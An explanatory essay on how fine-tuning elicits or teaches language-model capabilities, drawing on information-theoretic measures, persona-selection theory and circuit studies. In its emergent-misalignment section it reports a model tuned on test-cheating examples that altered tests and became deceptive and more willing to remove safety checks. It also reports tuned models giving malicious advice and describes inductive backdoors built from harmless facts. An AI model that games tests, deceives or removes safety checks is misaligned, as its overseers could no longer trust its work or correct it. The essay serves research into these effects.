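Suppose a base model is given a list of English words and can apply any of eight rules to them, such as translating them into French, giving their opposites or spelling them backwards. The list doesn't indicate which rule the user wants, so the model gives each rule's output a probability of 1/8. If all eight outputs are different, specifying the correct one takes $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and that one example is enough to identify the rule.

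Alice sends those three bits once, but they save up to three bits on every later example, so a tiny amount of information can greatly improve performance on a whole task. This works only because the model can already apply each of the eight rules. If the user wants something none of them produces, no example can select it, and the model has to learn it.

Yes-or-no answers usually rule out fewer rules. If four of the eight rules predict "yes" and four predict "no", the answer carries one bit and leaves four rules, so it takes three such examples to find the right one. A single "yes" can rule out seven rules, but only if just one rule predicted it. The model then gave that "yes" a probability of 1/8, so it carries three bits.

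Donoway and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which one example identifies one rule among $m$ while adding only $\log_2 k$ bits to the EDL, where $k$ is the number of possible answers. They assume that exactly one rule fits the observed answer and that the rules are spread evenly over the $k$ answers. Both can be true only if $k$ equals $m$, and then $\log_2 k$ is the same as the $\log_2 m$ bits needed to identify the rule. So a one-bit answer isn't enough to identify one rule among thousands. This matters less for language models than it might seem, because their answers are often whole sentences, which can carry many bits each.

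### Telling elicitation from teaching

If a model only needs to find out which rule applies, nearly all the useful information is in the first few examples, and the EDL per example falls as the dataset grows. If training in the eight-example run above had stopped after two examples, the EDL would already have been 4 bits, or 2 bits per example. After eight examples it is still 4 bits, or 0.5 bits per example.

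Teaching can produce a different pattern. Donoway and colleagues consider a skill made up of $K$ separate concepts. The model learns a concept from one example of it, which lowers its loss on all later examples of that concept by $\Delta$ bits. If each training example is about a randomly chosen concept, then after $n$ examples the expected EDL per example is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n}\approx\Delta\left(\frac{1-e^{-u}}{u}-e^{-u}\right)$$

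where $u=n/K$ is the average number of training examples per concept. With 100 concepts worth 4 bits each, the formula gives:

| Training examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 179 | 214 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |

After 20 examples, the model knows fewer than a fifth of the concepts and still does badly on most new questions, so most of what Alice has sent doesn't help it answer them. The EDL per example then rises as the model learns more concepts, peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, and falls once most examples repeat what the model already knows. A researcher can therefore train on datasets of increasing size and check whether the EDL per example rises before it falls.

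Learning a format can disguise this pattern. Suppose a model has to write "The answer is" and then one of eight options. The opening words take 6 bits to encode in the first example and none after that. The model gets no better at choosing the option during the first ten examples, so the option takes 3 bits every time. It would also take 3 bits on new questions, so it adds nothing to the EDL. The total EDL therefore stays at 6 bits from the first example to the tenth, while the EDL per example falls from 6 bits to 0.6. This looks just like elicitation, although the model still can't do the task. Scoring only the answer tokens, as mentioned earlier, avoids the mistake, and so does making sure the model knows the format before the measurement starts.

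Even after accounting for format, EDL measures prediction, and better prediction doesn't always mean better performance. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on a few worked solutions from a reasoning model. Just 29 solutions greatly improved the reasoning scores of the 32-billion-weight model. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-weight models gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples improved. A positive EDL in the smaller models would have reflected something they learned about the solutions, but not an ability to produce correct ones.

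*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the experiments that accompany the theory, covering several model families and tasks from arithmetic and science questions to instruction following. Elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example recovered a large fraction of a model's best score. Donoway and colleagues preview some of these results and report that the EDL per token fell steadily with more data in elicitation but rose at first in teaching.

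Those results depend on knowing which cases are elicitation, which is often disputed. To address this, the researchers created a latent capability themselves. For example, they taught a model multiplication in one notation, then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The earlier training changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure depends on what a model has already learned. But multiplication is an unusually well-defined skill, and it is harder to check in this way whether a base model already has something like good judgement about what to include in an answer.

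### Training a handful of weights

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and nine other researchers trained randomly chosen subsets of a model's weights and kept the rest fixed. Training only 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. Performance followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained weights increased. The pattern held across different tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

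At 16 bits each, a hundred weights take up 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, and ten thousand take up 20 kilobytes. Because the weights were chosen at random, recording which ones were chosen adds few bits, since anyone can reproduce the choice from a short seed. A deliberate choice of the best hundred weights out of 7 billion could carry about 2,700 bits, more than the values of the weights themselves. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* offers some independent support for random choice. In its experiments, training a small random selection of weights was competitive with LoRA when the number of trainable weights was similar.

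These numbers are upper bounds, since a better method might need fewer weights. They also don't show that a few examples are enough, because even a hundred weights can be trained on a large dataset. And closing half of the gap can be a small improvement if full fine-tuning doesn't help much.

Donoway and colleagues preview experiments in which tuning with a small adapter fell behind full fine-tuning once the EDL passed a certain number of bits per trainable weight. That limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight in elicitation and more than 1 in teaching. An adapter with 10,000 weights would therefore reach its limit at about 100 to 1,000 bits in elicitation, but only above 10,000 bits in teaching. They link the difference to how much information each kind of learning needs, but leave the theoretical explanation of the limits as an open question.

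### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose two-number version of the superficial alignment hypothesis appeared in the previous section, approach the problem from the other end. They start from a level of performance and look for the least information that achieves it. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a score of $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score on average:

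$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

If the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$, without having to count them in its own length, the conditional complexity is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to those weights. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

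$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

This difference captures the meaning of "latent" better than the conditional complexity alone. Suppose the task is to state a certain four-digit PIN. The PIN takes about 13 bits, so a very short program can make a language model state it. But an equally short program could print the PIN without any model, so the model contributes nothing. In school mathematics, the model seems to contribute a lot. A program without it would have to handle both ordinary English and arithmetic, while a program that can use it may need to supply very little. A randomly initialised network doesn't shorten the program for either task, so the definition correctly implies that neither capability is latent in it.

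Nobody knows how to estimate $C(T_\delta)$ for a task like school mathematics, because that requires finding the shortest program that solves it without a pretrained model. The length of a program that includes a trained model's weights is an upper limit, but the true value could be much lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure only the conditional complexity and assume that their tasks would be complex without a model.

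Even the conditional complexity is impossible to compute in general, but the length of any working program is an upper bound on it. The researchers wrote their programs as Python scripts that contain either a compressed prompt, compressed training examples that the script uses to tune the model before answering, or the weights of an adapter. Prompts worked best in the shortest programs, training examples in those of medium length, and adapters in the longest.

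Without any adaptation, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of that program was code, since the scripts for the short methods take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits without any prompt or examples, which leaves only about 650 to 1,530 bits for task-specific material. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.63 to 34.43.

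Further improvement was expensive. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), so the last six points took about 275 times as much information as the first 4,358 bits. Even the longest programs did not improve on this substantially. The smaller base models also needed long programs to reach their best scores. The table includes IFEval, a test of instructions that a computer can check, such as writing only in lower case:

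| Base model | Task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The program in the last row is about the same size, so it could contain an entirely different model. Its length gives no reason to think the best score was latent in SmolLM3, although a shorter program that nobody has found might reach that score too.

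The researchers also applied their methods to a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, even with 395,000 training examples available. The pretrained version scored 67.6%, so pretraining must have contributed a great deal, whether or not one calls the full score latent.

### How post-training shortens the program

After post-training, the same models needed much shorter programs. For the final versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score. Their best scores also rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

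Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it easy to reach. But post-training may also have taught the models new skills. It used 37.5 billion distinct tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for the Olmo3 family, much more than the small datasets in the previous section. It also included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the shorter programs. A model trained on school mathematics problems needs a shorter program to solve them whether the training elicited an old skill or taught a new one.

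### Why the two measures give different numbers

The eight-example run above has an EDL of 4 bits. A program that reproduces the training would be much longer. It would need the 8 bits of compressed answers, the questions, and a script of about 2,800 bits. At 100 bits per question, the total would be over 3,600 bits. The two numbers can't be compared directly because task complexity includes the questions, the code and whatever the final model still can't predict, all of which EDL leaves out.

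EDL leaves out the questions, so it can miss information when someone has picked them carefully. Choosing eight questions from a pool of a million can convey up to 144 bits. The theory assumes that the examples are a random sample from the task, in which case the choice conveys nothing. Curated datasets such as LIMA's don't meet that assumption.

Task complexity measures the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so an adapter that took hundreds of thousands of examples to train may still count as a short program. The researchers also don't count Python or its libraries toward that length. In theory, switching programming languages changes the measured length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task, but that amount could matter a good deal when the program is only about 4,000 bits long.

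Neither measure has a natural point where elicitation ends and teaching begins, and a single dataset may do both. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* compares tuning a model on correct answers with tuning it on answers it worked out itself. With about 2,000 training examples, the model's own answers recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement that correct answers gave, so the correct answers can't have added much that the model didn't know. With about 30,000 examples, the model's own answers no longer came as close, because performance rose faster with correct answers. The extra correct answers may have been teaching the model something new, or they may have been drawing out abilities that its own answers were too unreliable to draw out.

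## Fine-tuning as a choice among tasks and characters the model already represents

Fine-tuning may need so little information because it chooses among things a base model can already do. On this account, a base model predicts text by estimating what task or author produced it, and fine-tuning mostly changes that estimate.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the variety of pretraining data. The same question can appear in an exam paper or a forum thread, so to predict the next token well, a model must use the text so far as evidence about its source. If $z$ stands for the hidden task or author, the model's predictions should behave like a mixture:

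$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a continuation, $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that source $z$ produced the text, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that this source would continue it with $y$. The claim is only that the network predicts roughly as if it stored these two factors separately, which it doesn't need to do.

Fine-tuning could make the training responses more probable by changing what a given source would write, $p(y\mid x,z)$, or how probable each source is, $p(z\mid x)$. The most disputed premise is that it mostly changes how probable each source is. The argument for this premise is that changing those probabilities requires a smaller change to the model. A source also has habits that the training examples don't show, so making it more probable should change responses to other prompts too. This would explain why tuning on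 poems alone can lead a model to answer general requests.

Suppose a base model gives a helpful answerer a probability of 1%, and each training example is four times as likely to come from that answerer as from any other source. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds on the helpful answerer by four for each example. After ten examples they are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 4^{10}\approx 10{,}600\ \text{to}\ 1$$

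which is a probability of 99.99%. Most of the change comes early, since the probability is already 39% after three examples and 72% after four. An answerer that started at one in a billion would need 15 examples to reach even odds. One that started at zero would stay there, so this process can only select a source that the model already represents.

### Inferring a task from a prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first work to explain in-context learning as this kind of inference, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). One of its prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". Biographies often give a nationality after a name, so each example is evidence that the text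 is biographical and that a nationality should come next.

But the prompt is an odd biography. A real one would go on to Einstein's occupation, not to Gandhi, so the joins between examples are misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed in a simplified setting. Each document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step. The right concept $\theta^*$ wins as the number of examples grows if, for every other concept $\theta$,

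$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\varepsilon_{\mathrm{start}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{delim}}$$

where $k$ is the length of each example and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is how far the two concepts' predictions of its $j$-th token differ, on average. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the start of each example and from the separator between examples. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because they add useful evidence without adding joins.

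To test the theory, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens, and trained small language models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the pretraining documents all came from one concept, and when they contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. It also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were missing from pretraining, which is consistent with the idea that examples can only select an existing concept. That limit may not be general, because the survey describes later work in which transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, also learned new classes of function from a prompt.

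The experiment also shows that models with similar losses can behave differently. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and an in-context accuracy of 81.2%. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 95.8%.

The models weren't ideal reasoners, however. Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the order contained no information about the concept. Because these experiments concern prompts, they don't show that changing a model's weights works the same way.

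### Forgetting an ability or failing to recognise the task

We can test the account on weights by studying forgetting. When tuning on a new task lowers scores on an old one, the model may have lost the old ability, or it may have kept the ability but no longer use it on the right prompts. In the mixture, the first is a change in $p(y\mid x,z)$ and the second is a change in $p(z\mid x)$. Kotha and colleagues propose the second explanation in their task inference hypothesis, which attributes forgetting to conflicts over which task a prompt activates.

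In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by tuning four chat models on one language task after another. In one case, a model's object-counting score fell to 67% of its original level, then rose to 122% two tasks later. An erased ability shouldn't come back so quickly unless the later tasks happened to retrain it.

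The researchers also tried to restore lost performance without further training. For each task, they found the ten attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) that mattered most when the model did the task from worked examples. They summed these heads' average outputs to get a function vector, which represents the task inside the model. In one set of tests on HellaSwag, adding the original model's vector for that task to a tuned model's activations raised the score by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector for the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The weights stayed the same, so the tuned models must have kept some ability they were not using.

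Jiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting comes mainly from $p(z\mid x)$. This is probably too strong, because they report the best result from five layers, and recovery is only partial, so some of the forgetting may be real damage. A change in the function vector isn't conclusive evidence either, since *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) treats a large change as a possible sign that fine-tuning has damaged or erased the circuit for a task.

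One of their own results also fits the hypothesis poorly. After tuning on classification tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat lost roughly 10 points on HellaSwag without worked examples but about 35 points with five, even though examples should make the task easier to recognise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to connect prompts of this form with the new task, but damage to in-context learning itself could produce the same result.

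In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 20 paraphrases of a training instruction with the original and found that small changes in wording hardly affected performance on the task being trained but greatly affected performance on other tasks. In one experiment, where the instruction was to summarise product reviews, one paraphrase left the score on an earlier task 65% lower than the original wording did, and another left it 91% higher. The paraphrases with the lowest loss before training generally did the least harm. This fits the idea that a model needs less adjustment when it already recognises the task. But the paraphrases meant the same thing, so the models must also have responded to details of wording that don't change the task.

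### From tasks to characters

The hidden source in the mixture can also be a person, real or fictional. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends three works on this version of the idea, which are "Simulators" by the pseudonymous janus, "the void" by nostalgebraist, and a paper from Anthropic. "Simulators" calls a base model a simulator and the characters in the text it produces simulacra. Jozdien, cited earlier, used these terms to explain InstructGPT. In this explanation, tuning shifts and narrows the range of characters the model tends to produce, so that one who follows instructions appears without a special prompt. Base GPT-3 could also simulate a screenwriter, for example, but finding a prompt that made it do so would be harder than with InstructGPT.

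*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, argues that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, predicting the effect of a training example means asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not claim that the idea is original, and they are unsure how complete an explanation it is.

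In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no demonstrations of this, yet the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. It had applied a fact about a character to that character's behaviour. Other research found a direction in models' internal activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

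### Emergent misalignment

The best-known test case for this account is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the data presented it as educational, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result. The persona account explains the difference by what the code implies about its author. A malicious programmer is more likely than an honest one to add a flaw that nobody asked for. If the user asked for the flaw, an honest programmer would supply it too, so it barely changes the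 odds that the author is malicious. Marks and colleagues report that developers can use this to prevent the effect, by adding a request for insecure code to the training prompts.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 user questions in each area and tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. All the incorrect datasets caused broad misalignment on 44 test prompts, and none of the correct ones did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

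The effect does not require a large model or a large change to its weights. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model. Since a reward conveys much less information than a written response, Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The misaligned models' written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

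### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after tuning on bad advice. They narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 leading candidates, then selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

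The strongest of the ten features, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in pretraining documents on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Its increase in activity also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main experiments. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

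The two interventions show that the feature has a causal role. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a Bayesian account in which both this kind of steering and worked examples in a prompt change the model's estimate of a hidden concept. But the tuned models misbehaved in different ways depending on the dataset, and no model's pattern matched that of any single feature. Tuning may have raised the probability of several characters at once.

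Reversing the effect took very little data. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct but unrelated health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it seems to have lost most of its general misalignment but kept more of the specific habit. A shift between characters explains the drop in general misalignment well, but not the remaining tendency to write insecure code.

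*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in its subtitle as an erosion of safety alignment. On this view, narrow tuning damages the restraints that earlier post-training put in place. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this as a full explanation. They repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and found similarly high misalignment. Before the bad-advice training, this version had scored 7% on the misalignment test, but it gave harmful answers only in a few narrow areas.

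Another possible objection to the persona feature is that a feature chosen because it is active in a misaligned model may describe the misalignment without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then testing whether they account for the later misalignment and comparing them with matched random directions. Identifying the directions first gives better evidence that the tuning used something already present.

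### Old bird names

Harmless data can also change a model far beyond the subject of the training. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (abstract in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*) describes a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Marks and colleagues add that it gave the number of US states as 38. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* also presents 90 individually harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, to show how an attacker might exploit this kind of generalisation.

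A nineteenth-century author would use those bird names, so the mixture seems to explain the result. But a modern author with a taste for old bird names would use them too. If the two authors predict the training data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged:

$$\frac{p(\text{old author}\mid D)}{p(\text{modern author}\mid D)}=\frac{p(\text{old author})}{p(\text{modern author})}$$

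where $D$ is the training data. The broad change therefore depends on the base model having considered the nineteenth-century author more likely from the start. That is plausible, since old books are more common than modern writers with this particular habit, but it is an assumption about the model that someone would have to measure. The researchers acknowledge that explaining the result afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

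### Gradient descent and Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps. Bayes' rule counts each example once, while the result of gradient descent depends on the size of the steps and the number of passes through the data. The two can still point in the same direction. Take a toy model whose sources never change and whose only adjustable numbers are scores $a_z$, with the probability of source $z$ given by $\pi_z=e^{a_z}/\sum_k e^{a_k}$. For a training example $y$, the gradient is

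$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a_z}=p(z\mid y)-\pi_z$$

so a step raises a source's score whenever Bayes' rule would raise its probability. In the worked example above, one training example should move the helpful answerer from 1% to 3.9%. Gradient descent also raises its probability, but by an amount that depends on the learning rate. With enough passes through the same ten examples it would approach certainty, even if they were weak evidence.

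In a real network, fine-tuning can also change what each source writes, which the toy model rules out. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities over existing sources. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. On heads, the user will ask a harmless probability question, and on tails, the user will ask for a program to work out how best to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

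The model was continuing the user's text, and how a coin lands doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences, so post-training had changed more than which character speaks in the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but they also consider that the model itself may have acquired preferences.

### An account that can explain too much

A more serious difficulty is that one can usually find a character to fit the result, whatever it is. Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, for instance by altering the tests. The tuned model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. One could explain this by saying that a cheat is likely to deceive people but not to wish them harm. If the model had become malicious, one could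 have explained that too, by saying that a cheat is probably a bad person.

Marks and colleagues run a similar risk when they discuss behaviour that no ordinary character would show. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one model worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. This may be right, but if every strange output counts as a failed portrayal, none can be evidence against the account.

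Researchers could test this account by estimating from the base model how probable different characters are and how well each one predicts a new dataset, then forecasting the tuned model's behaviour on unrelated questions. An accurate forecast would be much stronger evidence for the account than another surprising result explained afterwards.

### Choosing a character or building one

Post-training could also combine traits the base model already represents into a new character. The persona selection model allows for some of this, since in it post-training refines the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, though in one study these made up under 1% of all features. Such features often concerned refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or the format of the dialogue.

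If tuning mainly chooses a character the model already represents, a few examples should bring along many traits that are absent from the tuning data, and characters common in pretraining should be the easiest to reach. If tuning builds the character, it should need more data as the number of traits grows, and traits missing from the data should often be missing from the result. Emergent misalignment fits the first prediction better, but it involves malicious and sarcastic characters, which are common in fiction. There are fewer examples of an assistant that is comfortable with being switched off or with working alongside many copies of itself. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about such AIs to the training data, which suggests that they don't expect ordinary post-training to find this character already in the model.

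The two accounts also differ on how much the assistant should change if developers change the pretraining data but keep post-training the same. It should change much more if post-training chooses among existing characters than if it builds one mostly from scratch, because the choice depends on how likely each character is under the base model. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) tried this by increasing the share of pretraining text that describes AI systems behaving badly or well. After post-training, the assistant behaved worse if the added descriptions were of bad behaviour and better if they were of good behaviour. This supports choosing over building from scratch, but the result would look much the same if the added text had taught the model habits that post-training failed to remove.

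## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

If fine-tuning mostly changes which abilities a model uses, the parts of the network that carry out those abilities should remain afterwards. Researchers can check this by comparing the network's internals before and after tuning.

### Tools for comparing two versions of a model

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which each layer updates. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

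To probe a network, researchers freeze its weights and train a simple classifier to predict some fact from the activations at one layer. If the classifier can predict how many times a letter occurs in a string, that layer's activations contain that information, although the network may not use it.

Pruning removes weights, neurons or attention heads. If removing a few neurons from a tuned model restores an ability it had before tuning, then tuning suppressed the ability without erasing it.

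Activation patching copies the activations of one part of a network from one run into another. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, that part carries information that affects the output. The two runs can use different texts, or the same text in two different models.

Researchers can also apply a single sparse autoencoder, the type of tool used to find the toxic persona feature, to a model before and after fine-tuning to see which features changed.

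### Wrappers around old abilities

It is hard to tell whether tuning gave a language model a new ability without knowing exactly what the model could do before. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building models with known abilities. They made some with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others from scratch on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

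In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. Most of its pretraining questions were about the letter *a*, and fewer were about *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some of the tuning datasets, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model that could count *a* could find the answer by adding one:

$$g(f(x))=f(x)+1$$

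Here $f(x)$ is the number of *a*'s in string $x$, and $g$ is what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a small transformation of an old ability's output. For a string with four *a*'s and five *b*'s, the wrapper correctly gives five as the number of *b*'s. It still gives five for a string with four *a*'s and nine *b*'s, because its only input is the number of *a*'s.

When only 0.1% of the pretraining questions of this kind had been about *b*, the tuned models did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When *b* had been more common in pretraining, they learned to count it properly, as long as some tuning strings broke the pattern.

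Removing 5 to 15 neurons from the models that had learned the shortcut restored much of their ability to count *a*'s and made them worse at the new task. Probes could still read the number of *a*'s from the middle of the network. In the Tracr models, which have readable attention patterns, the heads often kept attending to *a* after the model had learned to give answers about *b*.

Jain and colleagues also retrained fine-tuned models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If *b* had been common enough in pretraining, the models recovered the ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. If *b* had been rare, they took about 3,000. A model pretrained to count *b*, with no earlier training on *a*, took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a* and needed a higher learning rate.

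They repeated the test with small language models trained to write children's stories. They first tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table compares it with one of the tuned models that began at the same level:

| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist, tuned model | Stories with a twist, control |
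|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before this training, the two models looked equally unable to write twists, and in the end they did equally well. But the tuned model recovered much faster than the control, which is good evidence that it had kept something useful.

These experiments don't show that fine-tuning always produces a wrapper. The researchers put an easy shortcut in the data and used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. The Tracr models' attention patterns did change at the higher of these rates when there was no shortcut. The models that learned to count *b* properly had not been good at it before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these models learned it during fine-tuning.

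They count a model as having a capability if a linear probe can read the correct answer at some layer, even if the model never gives that answer. This definition suits the idea of a latent ability, but it makes it easier for an ability to count as having survived fine-tuning.

### One circuit in four models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

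Two versions of LLaMA, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were fine-tuned only on arithmetic. Their fine-tuning data contained no boxes, yet their accuracy rose from LLaMA's 66% to 82%. The researchers wanted to know whether the arithmetic training had given these models a new way to do the task.

They first used patching to find the attention heads that LLaMA needed, a set of 72 that they call a circuit. Then they kept these heads working in each model and fixed the output of every other head at its average:

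| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The heads found in the base model worked well in the other models, whereas random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less.

The heads also did the same jobs in all four models. Some computed the right object's position in the list, others passed this position on, and a last group used it to retrieve the object. The researchers tested this by copying in the position heads' outputs from a run on a different text. The model then tended to name the object at the position given by the other text.

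Finally, Prakash and colleagues gave LLaMA and an arithmetic-tuned model the same prompt and copied the outputs of the tuned model's fetching heads into LLaMA. This raised LLaMA's accuracy to the tuned model's level. LLaMA could therefore use the tuned model's activations directly, which would be surprising if tuning had replaced the old method with an unrelated one. But these outputs already encode the object that the tuned model has found, so copying them partly gives LLaMA the answer.

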